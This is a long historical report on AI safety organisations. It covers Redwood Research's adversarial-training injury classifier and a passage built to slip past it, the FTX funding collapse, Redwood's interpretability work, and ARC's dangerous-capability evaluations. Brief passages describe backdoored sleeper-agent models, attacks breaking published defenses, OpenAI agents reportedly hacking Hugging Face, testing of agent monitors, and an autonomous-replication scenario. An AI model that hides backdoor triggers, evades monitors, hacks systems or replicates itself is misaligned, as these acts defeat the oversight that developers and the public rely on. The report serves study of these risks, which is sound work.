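Redwood Research presented the doubling as a success in its May 2022 announcement. It described the work as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of a model behaving well only during training. It also said that finding one failure by labeling random sentences would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

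Readers soon questioned this. One pointed out that the comparison was unfair, because a contractor trying to break the classifier without the tool would also do much better than random sampling. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, agreed. The paper's claim that the word-replacement feature made attacks ten times faster came from an informal test with one contractor. In a later comparison, the tools made contractors only about twice as fast at finding the relatively weak failures they usually found.

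Another commenter, who had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, asked whether the project had worked. The commenter thought the first doubling in difficulty was probably the easiest to achieve. Ziegler replied that he had hoped for more too, but still thought the classifier was quite robust by machine learning standards. He guessed that someone without tools would need several hours to find a clear failure. He also thought a few thousand adversarial examples were too few for a model of its size, and that larger models would learn more from each one.

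By August, Ziegler was less positive. He told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing." The team had hoped to make failures on ordinary stories much rarer, but adversarial training had not measurably changed their rate. In hindsight, he did not find this very surprising. The classifier had become more resistant to the attacks it trained on, but probably not much more resistant to some others.

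*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, was harsher. Redwood's team wrote that the project had value as a learning experience but had produced much less progress on alignment than it had hoped. The team regretted giving a misleading impression in May and added a note to the original announcement saying that its tone had been too positive.

The team had also found two new problems. One was that the classifier had never properly learned its adversarial examples. It should have scored most of the injurious ones above 50 percent, but it scored more than 99 percent of a held-out set of tool-made examples below that, although people had labeled most such examples as injurious. The strict threshold hid this weakness because the system rejected sentences with scores as low as 1 percent, so it could block an attack even when the classifier rated it as almost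 certainly harmless.

A more obvious problem was that the classifier could also miss explicit injuries. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a member of the team produced a passage in which a couple quietly enjoy a garden until the man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly." Just before dying, he sharply gives some advice about patrol vehicles and watercraft. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent, low enough for the filter to accept the passage.

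This failure was much worse for the project than the ambiguous sentences the classifier had missed in ordinary stories, because Redwood had set out to eliminate the most flagrant failures and this passage plainly described a man dying. The passage is bizarre, and the generator was very unlikely to write it unprompted, but Redwood had deliberately allowed such passages because it wanted protection against unusual situations.

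### What the team thought went wrong

Redwood offered several explanations, which it labeled informed speculation. The first was that it had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury barely recognizable. Typically, one character slits another's throat in the prompt, and the continuation vaguely implies that someone else did the same the day before. Redwood did not blame the contractors, who had done what it asked. Because it had trained the classifier mostly on these borderline injuries, it was not surprised that the classifier still missed flagrant ones. It thought it should have rewarded contractors for finding the worst failures they could.

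Redwood also thought it had retrained the classifier too rarely. Many contractors found a simple trick for fooling it and kept using that trick. If Redwood had retrained after every small batch, the trick would soon have stopped working and the contractors would have had to find others.

Too little retraining may also have made the results look better than they were. Passages written with the tool have an odd style, with words no ordinary author would choose. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to treat that style as a sign of injury, and that it had become little better at recognizing injuries. In that case, the 26 minutes mainly show that repeating the same kind of attack had become harder. More rounds would have forced contractors to write passages that looked like ordinary fiction. Redwood expected the same problem with much more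 advanced AI, where a model trained against attacks that are too weak may learn to resist those attacks but remain dangerous otherwise.

The most important explanation was that Redwood had chosen the wrong task. The classifier often failed because it lacked the skill to understand, for example, that a darkening trouser leg means blood. A larger model would have failed less often, but this would have taught Redwood little about alignment. The team worried about catastrophes that require great competence, such as an AI system breaking into a data center and feeding false information to its operators. A system that can do this should also be able to refrain, and a weaker system is safe by default because it can't do it.

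Redwood thought that counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator itself would have brought its experiment closer to this. A weak generator would then almost never have failed, because describing an injury vividly takes some ability. Any generator that did fail would have known enough about injuries to learn to avoid them.

This weakness was at least partly visible from the beginning. In September 2021, Shlegeris wrote that he did not want to count failures in which the generator also did not understand that someone was hurt, but was not sure how to define them. Christiano had also pointed out that the model's mistakes were unintentional, whereas the danger came from a system waiting for an opportunity to do harm. He thought this made the project perhaps half as valuable, but still well worth doing. The final measurements nevertheless counted every injury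 that human labelers recognized, whether or not the models had understood it. By the standard Redwood set for itself in its question-and-answer session, this part of the failure is hard to excuse as bad luck.

### Why Redwood did not call it a negative result

Redwood concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily on a difficult task while making many mistakes. It denied that the experiment was a negative result, which would have shown that adversarial training cannot make a language model reliable, or at least does not work under reasonable conditions. The small classifier, borderline examples and infrequent retraining could each explain the outcome, and the experiment could not distinguish their effects from a weakness in the method.

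The reasoning is sound, but it does not help the method much. Redwood had chosen the easiest task it could that still needed human judges, and a capable team had worked on it for months. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* put the effort at a dozen researchers and thousands of dollars of computing. If adversarial training needs better execution than this on a toy problem, there is reason to doubt that an AI company in a hurry would get it right on a real one.

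The project ended with a list of correctable mistakes, so the original idea still needed a better test. Redwood's team intended to run one. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and moved to simpler tasks on which a program could check for failures automatically, without the expense and delay of human labelers. Among other things, it wanted to find out whether a model had to train on the worst failures and how often it needed retraining. But Redwood was already working on interpretability as well, and soon shifted its main effort there. Outside critics discussed the classifier project in 2023.

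Ziegler and colleagues published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. A donor who judged the project only by its publications would have considered it a success.

### Later work on adversarial training

Later experiments supported Redwood's concern about models that learn to resist only the attacks used in training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behavior with adversarial training. The models learned to behave well on the attackers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, and training had made them better at recognizing it. Shlegeris later argued, in a post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Adversarial Training* page, that looking for bad behavior this way was unlikely to provide strong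 evidence that a model was not scheming.

Filters like Redwood's have been more successful at stopping people from misusing AI. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used classifiers to screen both users' requests and the model's answers. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a general way past it, although it also refused many harmless requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 other published defenses, some of which relied on training the model, and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of those defenses.

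## The loss of FTX money, November 2022 to 2024

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which had reportedly promised Redwood a large grant, immediately stopped paying grants. Other grantees had to decide what to do with FTX money they had already received. Many turned to the remaining funders, the largest of which had less to give than a year earlier.

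### Eight months of fast money

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022, mainly with money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. According to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), it had committed $210 million by September 1, though some of that had not yet been paid.

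The fund moved much faster than its peers. Applicants had three weeks to respond to its open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 awards worth $27 million. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders, known as regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award at their discretion. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours, whereas SFF's applicants wait months.

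By June the fund had made 76 grants and investments in artificial intelligence, worth about $20 million, or 15 percent of its spending. Regrantors had chosen 60 of them. LTFF paid out $12 million across all its subjects in 2022, according to a 2023 appeal for donations by Linch, one of its managers. FTX's share of all AI safety funding is harder to estimate because the fund sorted grants into its own categories, and some of the $34 million it listed under effective altruism may also have reached people working on AI.

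Nearly half of the fund's 262 awards were for less than $50,000, and these totaled about $2 million. The 41 largest accounted for $109 million, most of the money awarded.

The fund's team resigned on November 10, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), or on November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to Howcroft. The team warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments.

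### Grants that never arrived

Outside critics of Redwood later reported that the Future Fund had granted it $6.6 million but paid none of the money. They counted about $21 million in other grants to Redwood, a third of it for a shared office, so the FTX money would have increased its funding by almost a third. Redwood survived, probably because Open Philanthropy had supplied $20 million of the money it did receive. Redwood laid people off in this period, but the critics linked the layoffs to changes in its research plans.

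Individual grantees had less to fall back on. Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant from the fund to cover his fees and living costs. The money had not arrived by November. His college gave him until January 31 to find another source, Howcroft reported. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

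Grantees like Kettnaker had made commitments before receiving the money. A nonprofit takes the same risk when it hires staff or signs a lease based on a promised grant, and its runway shortens as soon as the grant falls through.

### Returning the money

Grantees that had already been paid risked a clawback, in which they would have to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate repays creditors with whatever the company owned or the estate can recover. Under American law the estate can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about August 13, 2022. It can also bring a fraudulent conveyance claim, which alleges that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. These claims are harder to prove but can cover transfers made up to two years before the filing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX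 filed, so all its grants fell within that period.

ARC decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant without waiting for a demand. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) states that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and that ARC would set it aside until it could return it. ARC found this decision straightforward because it still had most of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the question was more complex for groups that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant, minus its legal and administrative costs.

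BERI, a charity that supports university researchers working on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings.

The sums were much larger at Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed both CEA and EA Funds. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, reported that the group's American arm had asked the court to approve a settlement repaying everything it received from FTX in 2022, about $22.5 million. A reply in *Habryka's Quick takes* said that Effective Ventures had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute. That mattered to LTFF, which accounted for about $750,000 of the FTX funding. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy, which many grantees hoped would replace FTX's funding, was paying.

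Habryka's own organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, did not settle early. It said it had offered the estate a large fraction of its assets and cash reserves, more than it had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX collapsed. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer, then filed a complaint, which Lightcone said it would fight. The complaint also covered a $1 million escrow deposit that Lightcone said it had never owned.

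For small recipients, the threat of clawback was often worse than the outcome. According to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. But many people who had received less than $50,000 got clawback letters, and they could not know which donations the lawyers would consider too small to pursue.

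The uncertainty lasted two years because that was how long the estate had to file claims. In April 2023 a lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, had contacted him, and that many such people were going to "sit tight". A cautious group would have kept its grant in reserve for those two years, and so could not have spent it on salaries even if the estate never demanded it back. Molly (2024) reported that the deadline passed in November 2024 without the estate asking to extend it. After that, American law would probably protect recipients who had neither been sued by the estate nor agreed to give it more time.

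Some recipients still felt obliged not to keep the money. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes receiving $33,000 and spending most of it on the intended work. About $6,000 remained after the legal duty to return it had lapsed, and the piece concludes that keeping money that came from theft was indefensible.

### Open Philanthropy pauses

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building in November 2022, after FTX collapsed, although it had no money invested in FTX. It expected many more groups to ask it for money, which meant funding a smaller percentage of them or giving some of them less. It continued to honor existing commitments, make some urgent grants and protect its core grantees from serious disruption.

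The loss of FTX money was one reason Open Philanthropy became more selective, but it would have had to do so anyway. Its spending and the number of people seeking grants had grown, while its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped.

Commenters disagreed about how many FTX grantees to rescue. One argued that a project did not deserve support just because FTX had funded it, and suggested grants of about three months to help people move on. Another said that the people and ideas were still there and had already been vetted, so each remaining dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This commenter suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about and starting from its answer.

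Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whose FTX money had never arrived and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. It did not promise to fund either group, and it let other large donors contribute to the effort or review particular kinds of applications themselves. It recommended $753,162 to individual FTX grantees whose projects would not continue as planned, to help them change careers. That figure excludes its grants to organizations.

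The general pause lasted less than two months. By late January 2023, Open Philanthropy had given its staff new guidance on which projects were good enough to fund. The delay was an inconvenience for well-funded groups, but a group with three months of runway could have lost most of the time it had to look for money elsewhere.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

LTFF's funding shortfall became public in August 2023. Its managers thought there were enough good applications to justify spending $1 million a month, but the fund was taking in much less. Linch calculated the gap for the next six months as follows.

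| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants LTFF wanted to make | $6.0 million |
| Its share of EA Funds' operating costs | $0.2 million |
| Donations it expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match for those donations | $1.4 million |
| Shortfall | $4.1 million |

Open Philanthropy had agreed to give LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The expected donations would draw $1.4 million of that, and another $1.05 million from donors would draw the remaining $2.1 million. Donors would then have to cover the last $950,000 without a match, so LTFF asked them for about $2 million more than it expected to receive.

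EA Funds published a slightly lower estimate of $3.84 million. It was lower because calebp, in *EA Funds organisational update*, left out operating costs and expected slightly more in donations. Both figures measure how much LTFF wanted to give but could not, and neither means it was about to miss payments on grants it had already promised.

The shortage still affected researchers. Many people finishing SERI MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, had applied to LTFF for money to continue their projects. Habryka, who also helped manage the fund, said these applications were better than usual and could not wait. Lawrence Chan, another of its managers, wanted to fund a third to half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, but LTFF was on course to fund a much smaller share.

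Linch thought the FTX crash had probably caused much of the decline in donations, both directly and by leaving other organizations with larger funding gaps, so that they were now competing for the same donors. Weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had probably contributed too. Part of the shortage also came from a decision by Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40 percent of LTFF's funding in 2022. In 2023 it replaced its fixed grant with the match because both sides wanted LTFF to be more independent.

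By September 13, the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for LTFF, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the period. In November, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (calebp, 2023) used invented examples to show donors the kinds of promising applications the fund was still rejecting for lack of money. By December 21, donors had given at least $1.75 million, enough to claim the whole $3.5 million match, bringing the total to at least $5.25 million in about four months.

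### Did small organizations close because of FTX?

There is little evidence for the common claim that FTX's collapse forced many small organizations to close. Kettnaker lost his funding and left Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy paid other individuals to change careers, but no organization closed in these cases. The bankruptcy did close the Future Fund. Redwood survived without its unpaid grant, and ARC had donors ready to replace the money it returned.

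AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, closed in the same period. The person who decided to shut it down did not mention FTX in a reply to calebp, but said that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision.

A lack of documented closures does not show that there were none. A two-person project under a fiscal sponsor can end without filing anything, and someone who planned to start an organization with FTX money may have taken a job instead. An anonymous grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That number may be too high, since by mid-June the fund had made only 119 awards below $50,000 to recipients of any kind, but it kept making grants after that and some grantees passed money on to others.

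Even where a small group did close, it would be hard to separate the effect of losing FTX money from other funding problems at the time. Donors had lost money on technology shares and cryptocurrency, and Open Philanthropy was becoming more selective for several reasons. Blaming FTX with confidence would require evidence that the group relied on FTX money, looked for a replacement without finding one, and would otherwise have had enough to continue.

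### Dependence on one large funder

FTX's collapse left Open Philanthropy as the main funder of many projects that FTX had supported, and Open Philanthropy was closely tied to the alternative funders. It had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs the previous year. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), also worked at Open Philanthropy. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds.

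Open Philanthropy and EA Funds began to separate in 2023. Bergal was to step down as chair, and Zabel was to stop meeting the head of EA Funds. calebp hoped this would make small projects less reliant on one funder and more willing to disagree with it. Zabel wanted the match to amplify the judgment of donors outside Open Philanthropy, so the match excluded the very largest donors. LTFF was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar from other donors and so still supplied two-thirds of the matched money.

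Funding was still highly concentrated in 2025. By the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s rough estimates, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided about 80 percent of the combined AI safety funding from itself, Longview and SFF that year. It gave more than ten times as much in 2025 as LTFF did in its whole existence.

If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give as much in 2026 as the *Bulletin* projects, and Coefficient and SFF give the same as in 2025, Coefficient's share of the four funders' total will fall to just under 40 percent. A group that loses Coefficient's support could then ask the other funders for a large grant, if its work fits their priorities.

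## Redwood Research's interpretability work and its reassessment, 2022–2026

At the end of 2022, Redwood Research's leaders were losing faith in their second research agenda. They had developed a way to score explanations of how language models work, and the explanations were getting low scores. FTX's collapse had recently cost Redwood a reported $6.6 million grant, but the leaders don't mention money in their own accounts of the change.

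In late 2021, Redwood took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Redwood's leaders thought the injury classifier was going well and decided to split their researchers between adversarial training and interpretability. The possible benefit was large because people who could read a model's internal computations well enough could check whether it was plotting against them before deploying it. Researchers at Anthropic had also shared some promising unpublished work.

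Shlegeris also had a more personal reason for the choice. He thought he was unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts and expected the field to reward that. He and Ryan Greenblatt discussed the choice at length in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which Redwood released in January 2026. Greenblatt, who began working with Redwood around December 2021, soon joined him on the project.

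### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

Redwood's best-known interpretability result concerns how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that was already tiny by 2022 standards, completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary," as most readers would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Shlegeris, a co-author, had urged the team to find the biggest circuit (a set of components that together produce a behavior) anyone had found.

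The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 test sentences. The right name's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words in a text. To find the heads that mattered, the team ran the model on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, then substituted one head's output from that run into the original run, along a single route through the network. If the gap shrank, the head had been carrying information the model used. The team began with the heads that directly affected the answer and worked backward to the heads that fed into them.

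This led to 26 heads, most of which contribute to one of three steps:

1. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Middle heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John."
3. Late heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two of the 26 attention heads made the right answer less likely by lowering the score of whichever name they attended to. The researchers guessed that this made the model less confident, which reduced its training loss when it was wrong.

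More surprisingly, when they disabled all three main name movers, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. Researchers often test whether a component matters by removing it, but this result showed that the test can mislead them, since a model may rely on a component and still do well without it.

The team then checked how much of the behavior its circuit explained. With every other attention head fixed at an average output, the circuit kept 87 percent of the gap. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit included everything relevant, the two should get worse by similar amounts. They did when the team removed heads at random or a whole group with the same function. But a search for the most damaging combinations found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly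 the size of the original gap.

The explanation also covered only attention heads and left out the MLPs, the layers that make up most of the rest of the model. When the team removed every MLP after the first, the model could not do the task at all.

Knowing the circuit did help the team make the model fail. Because the model relies on detecting which name appears twice, the researchers repeated the other name too, adding "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

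### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues had designed their checks for one circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, proposed a test intended to work on almost any explanation and produce a single number.

The method tests an explanation of a network by making replacements that shouldn't hurt the network's performance if the explanation is correct. If a part of the network is supposed to be irrelevant to a task, the tester can replace its output with the output it gives on another input chosen at random. If a part is supposed to detect one fact about the input, the tester can replace its output with the output it gives on any other input for which that fact is the same.

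Redwood illustrated this with a small network that takes three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C process the numbers and pass their results to part D, which gives the answer. The table shows a proposed explanation and how it applies to two inputs.

| Part | Supposed job | On 5, 6, 7 | On 8, 0, 4 | May the tester swap its output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
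| A | Check whether the first number is above 3 | yes | yes | Yes |
| B | Check whether the second number is above 3 | yes | no | No |
| C | Nothing relevant | any | any | Yes |
| D | Answer yes if A or B does | yes | yes | Yes |

Suppose the network is working on 5, 6, 7. The test could go as follows:

1. The tester replaces A's output with the output A gives on 8, 0, 4. Both 5 and 8 are above 3, so this should make no difference.
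2. The tester leaves B alone, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. To swap B's output, the tester would need another input with a second number above 3.
3. The tester replaces C's output with its output on 8, 0, 4, or on any other input.
4. D combines these outputs. If the explanation is right, the network still answers yes.

Now suppose the explanation is wrong, and C checks the second number while B does nothing. The tester wouldn't notice on 5, 6, 7, because the 5 is enough for a yes. But on 1, 6, 7, the right answer depends on the 6. If the tester replaces C's output with its output from 8, 0, 4, the network no longer detects the 6 and wrongly answers no.

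Because one swap can miss a mistake, the full procedure makes as many permitted swaps as possible at once and averages the results over many inputs. For one network, a single run combined pieces of up to 51 inputs.

Researchers had usually tested components by setting their output to zero or, as Wang and colleagues did, to an average. Redwood objected that this can put a network into a state it never normally enters, so that its performance changes for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested. Substituting the component's output on a different input at least uses a value that the component really produces.

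### What the explanations recovered

Redwood tried the method on two small models. The first determined whether a string of parentheses was balanced, with each opening parenthesis matched by a closing one. Redwood proposed that three attention heads produced the answer. Two checked that the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third checked that the string never closed more parentheses than it had opened. Redwood then added claims about where these heads got their information.

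The second model had two layers and contained induction heads, which help the model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the model predict "B" when "A" appears again. The simple explanation was that the head finds an earlier copy of the current word and copies the word after it. Redwood then revised this explanation to allow the head to compare three consecutive words and receive information by more routes.

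A score of 100 percent means that a model performs as well after the swaps as before. For the parentheses model, a score of 0 percent means that it performs as it would if someone shuffled the correct answers.

| Explanation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Parentheses: three heads, with details of the first two | 88% |
| Parentheses: three heads, with details of the third | 84% |
| Parentheses: three heads, with all the details | 72% |
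| Induction: simple explanation | 35% |
| Induction: revised explanation | 86% |

The parentheses scores fell as the explanation became more specific, because each added detail allowed more swaps and gave the explanation more ways to fail. Redwood called these results reasonably but not completely accurate. The improvement on induction shows that the method could lead researchers to a better explanation. But that explanation was much more complicated than the simple one, and the model was far smaller than any that people worried about.

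A high score would not have proved an explanation correct either. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. An explanation can also score too well by omitting components that push the model away from the right answer, as two attention heads in GPT-2 small do.

When Redwood published causal scrubbing, it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work, but it dropped interpretability a few months later. In a later comment on Redwood's post, Shlegeris wrote that the project's core contribution was its negative results. He added that induction heads turned out not to be the simple circuit many people claimed, and that the method gave "mediocre results" for the name-completion circuit.

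### Why the leaders changed their minds

Shlegeris remembers the doubts becoming serious around December 2022. During a week's break in an interpretability training program that Redwood was running, he wondered whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and his colleagues had scored various explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and he found the scores unimpressive. Greenblatt felt that the published literature had led them to greatly overestimate how well people understood these models.

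Greenblatt's own research, most of which Redwood never published, supported the same conclusion. He studied how models with two to four layers predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He chose this because it makes a relatively large difference to how well a model predicts text, whereas researchers often choose behaviors that look easy to explain. After reading a lot of web text, he found many small rules that added to and corrected one another, with no simple way to write them down. He concluded that researchers who find one mechanism behind a behavior can easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

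The leaders also tried to list problems that required looking inside a model. For many of these, the sensible first project did not require an explanation that people could understand. In a later project, Redwood tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The team started with sophisticated methods based partly on causal scrubbing but eventually found that simple ones worked better.

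Shlegeris and Greenblatt partly blamed how they had worked, saying they had spent too long developing methods and computing infrastructure. Shlegeris wished they had behaved more like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they saw. His talent for mathematical concepts turned out not to be the most important skill. Greenblatt attributed many of their mistakes to "just generically not being very good researchers."

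If Redwood did the research badly, as that last explanation suggests, its failure is weaker evidence that the research was impossible. The same was true of the injury classifier, but the evidence is somewhat better here because explanations that other groups had proposed also had disappointing scores. The evidence came mostly from small models, however, and Greenblatt warned that his findings might not fully carry over to larger ones, though he suspected that size mostly did not help.

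In his comment on causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that he didn't think anyone would. He wished Redwood had never researched interpretability. Greenblatt told him on the podcast that not doing it might have been pretty reasonable, but worried that Redwood had since overcorrected and was attempting too little ambitious research.

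Neither of them dismisses all interpretability work. Shlegeris thinks it may be useful for other reasons, as long as researchers admit they have changed the goal. He recommends judging work on a model's internals by whether it improves performance on a practical task. In 2023, Redwood turned to safety measures meant to work even if a model is misaligned.

### A plan to dissolve

Redwood had grown quickly before its leaders were sure what it should do. In mid-2021 they planned to double the technical staff every six months. Donors had money for AI safety, FTX was near the height of its success, and many talented people wanted to enter the field. Redwood grew from about six people to around 20 in a year, counting interns and part-time staff.

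Redwood's staff then shrank. Many of the 20 had been temporary, and others left as the leaders lost interest in interpretability and the adversarial training project struggled. Some of them chose to go, while Shlegeris wanted others to leave. Redwood had four full-time staff by the time it wrote the first paper on its new agenda, in late 2023.

Redwood's leaders then considered closing it, even though they thought the new research was going unusually well. Redwood still depended on AI companies to adopt its ideas, and its leaders thought they could probably achieve more from inside those companies. The plan was to publish the paper, promote it with some blog posts, dissolve Redwood and take jobs at AI companies.

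The possibility affected Redwood even though it never happened. When employees asked how secure their jobs were, the leaders said not at all. Redwood became less interested in hiring, and candidates in joining. Eventually only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left on the research side.

They have not explained in detail why they stayed. On the podcast, Greenblatt said only that they had decided against dissolving for "a bunch of different factors," and that they had somewhat changed their view that the work belonged inside companies. Independence may have been one attraction, though neither man gave it as the reason. Both men think that some safety researchers at Anthropic feel unable to speak frankly about their employer's plans, and an outside group can also work with several companies at once.

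If Redwood's founders had gone ahead, it would have closed because they believed in its latest research and wanted companies to use it. Someone counting closures from public filings could easily have mistaken this for a failure.

### The case for the interpretability work

Shlegeris's regret depends partly on hindsight. In late 2021, few people had tried to explain a complete behavior of a real language model, and the possible benefits were very large, so it was worth finding out how well it could be done. Redwood spent about a year on the question, developed a test called causal scrubbing that its own explanations could fail, and published the results. The work gave its leaders a clearer answer than the injury classifier had, and Shlegeris says causal scrubbing helped persuade them to stop this line of research.

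Other researchers also found the name-completion circuit useful. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as its test case because the right answer is a single word, the sentences are easy to vary and there is earlier work to compare with. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5, a much later language model, could describe its main parts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's answer, which credits the discovery to Anthropic rather than Redwood.

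Causal scrubbing has had less influence. Shlegeris thought researchers had little incentive to use a method that was annoying to set up and made their explanations look bad. He said most of them did not accept that a low score meant an explanation was seriously wrong. A reply to his comment listed several uses on toy models, including one in which an earlier explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well. This suggests that some explanations can score well, though modular arithmetic is a much neater task than writing English.

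The work's popularity among researchers is weak evidence that it made AI safer. Shlegeris values the name-completion paper partly for showing that models are messier than people had hoped, and a better argument for the work is that Redwood learned this early. Devoting a year and much of its staff to learning it is harder to defend, since Redwood's leaders now think a series of small, quick experiments would have taught them more.

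### Redwood in late 2026

Redwood has grown again, though more cautiously. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded the podcast in 2025, Redwood had 12 full-time employees and planned to hire more. Shlegeris said one lesson of its history was to work out what an organization wants to do before hiring a lot of people.

He was still uneasy about money. Redwood was considering spending $1 million, a substantial fraction of its funds, on a dataset, and he thought two weeks of staff time might halve the price. Friends at Open Philanthropy seemed to think he should feel more secure than he did. He said he was afraid of overpaying, even for something he would defend as sensible.

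Redwood Research no longer lists interpretability among the focus areas on its website. The organization studies how to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, looks for evidence that models deceive their developers, and advises governments and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In August 2026 its chief scientist and two METR staff members published an investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A Redwood employee and someone from METR also spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Redwood's leaders had once expected to do this kind of work by joining an AI company.

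## Teams that separated from a parent nonprofit: METR and Constellation, 2022–2026

METR began in 2022 as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's small theory group. It left at the end of 2023 and is now much larger than ARC. At about the same time, Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood Research ran for about twenty organizations, separated from Redwood and became an independent charity. There is no sign that a failed research program caused either separation, so it is reasonable to count both as successes.

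### An evaluations team among theorists

Christiano founded ARC in 2021. The explainer *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* lists eliciting latent knowledge as one of its research directions, which means finding a way to make an AI system honestly report what it knows. For example, suppose a thief takes a diamond from a vault and tapes a photograph of it over the security camera. The AI system guarding the vault may know the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by checking its reports against the footage, it may have learned to report whatever the footage shows. A few mathematicians can work on this kind of problem with little money or equipment.

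Beth Barnes came to ARC from OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that she and Christiano had discussed, among other things, what a good AI company should do. Her work grew into a team, ARC Evals, which tested whether AI models were capable enough to be dangerous. The researchers started with a scenario for a catastrophe, listed what a model would have to do in it, and turned some of those activities into tasks they could run repeatedly.

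They concentrated on autonomous replication, in which a model survives on a rented server, obtains money and computing power, and uses them to make more copies of itself. ARC Evals described a typical test:

1. The researchers give the model a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and explain which tools it can use.
2. The model reasons in writing and proposes an action.
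3. If the action is safe and legal, the researchers carry it out and show the model the result.
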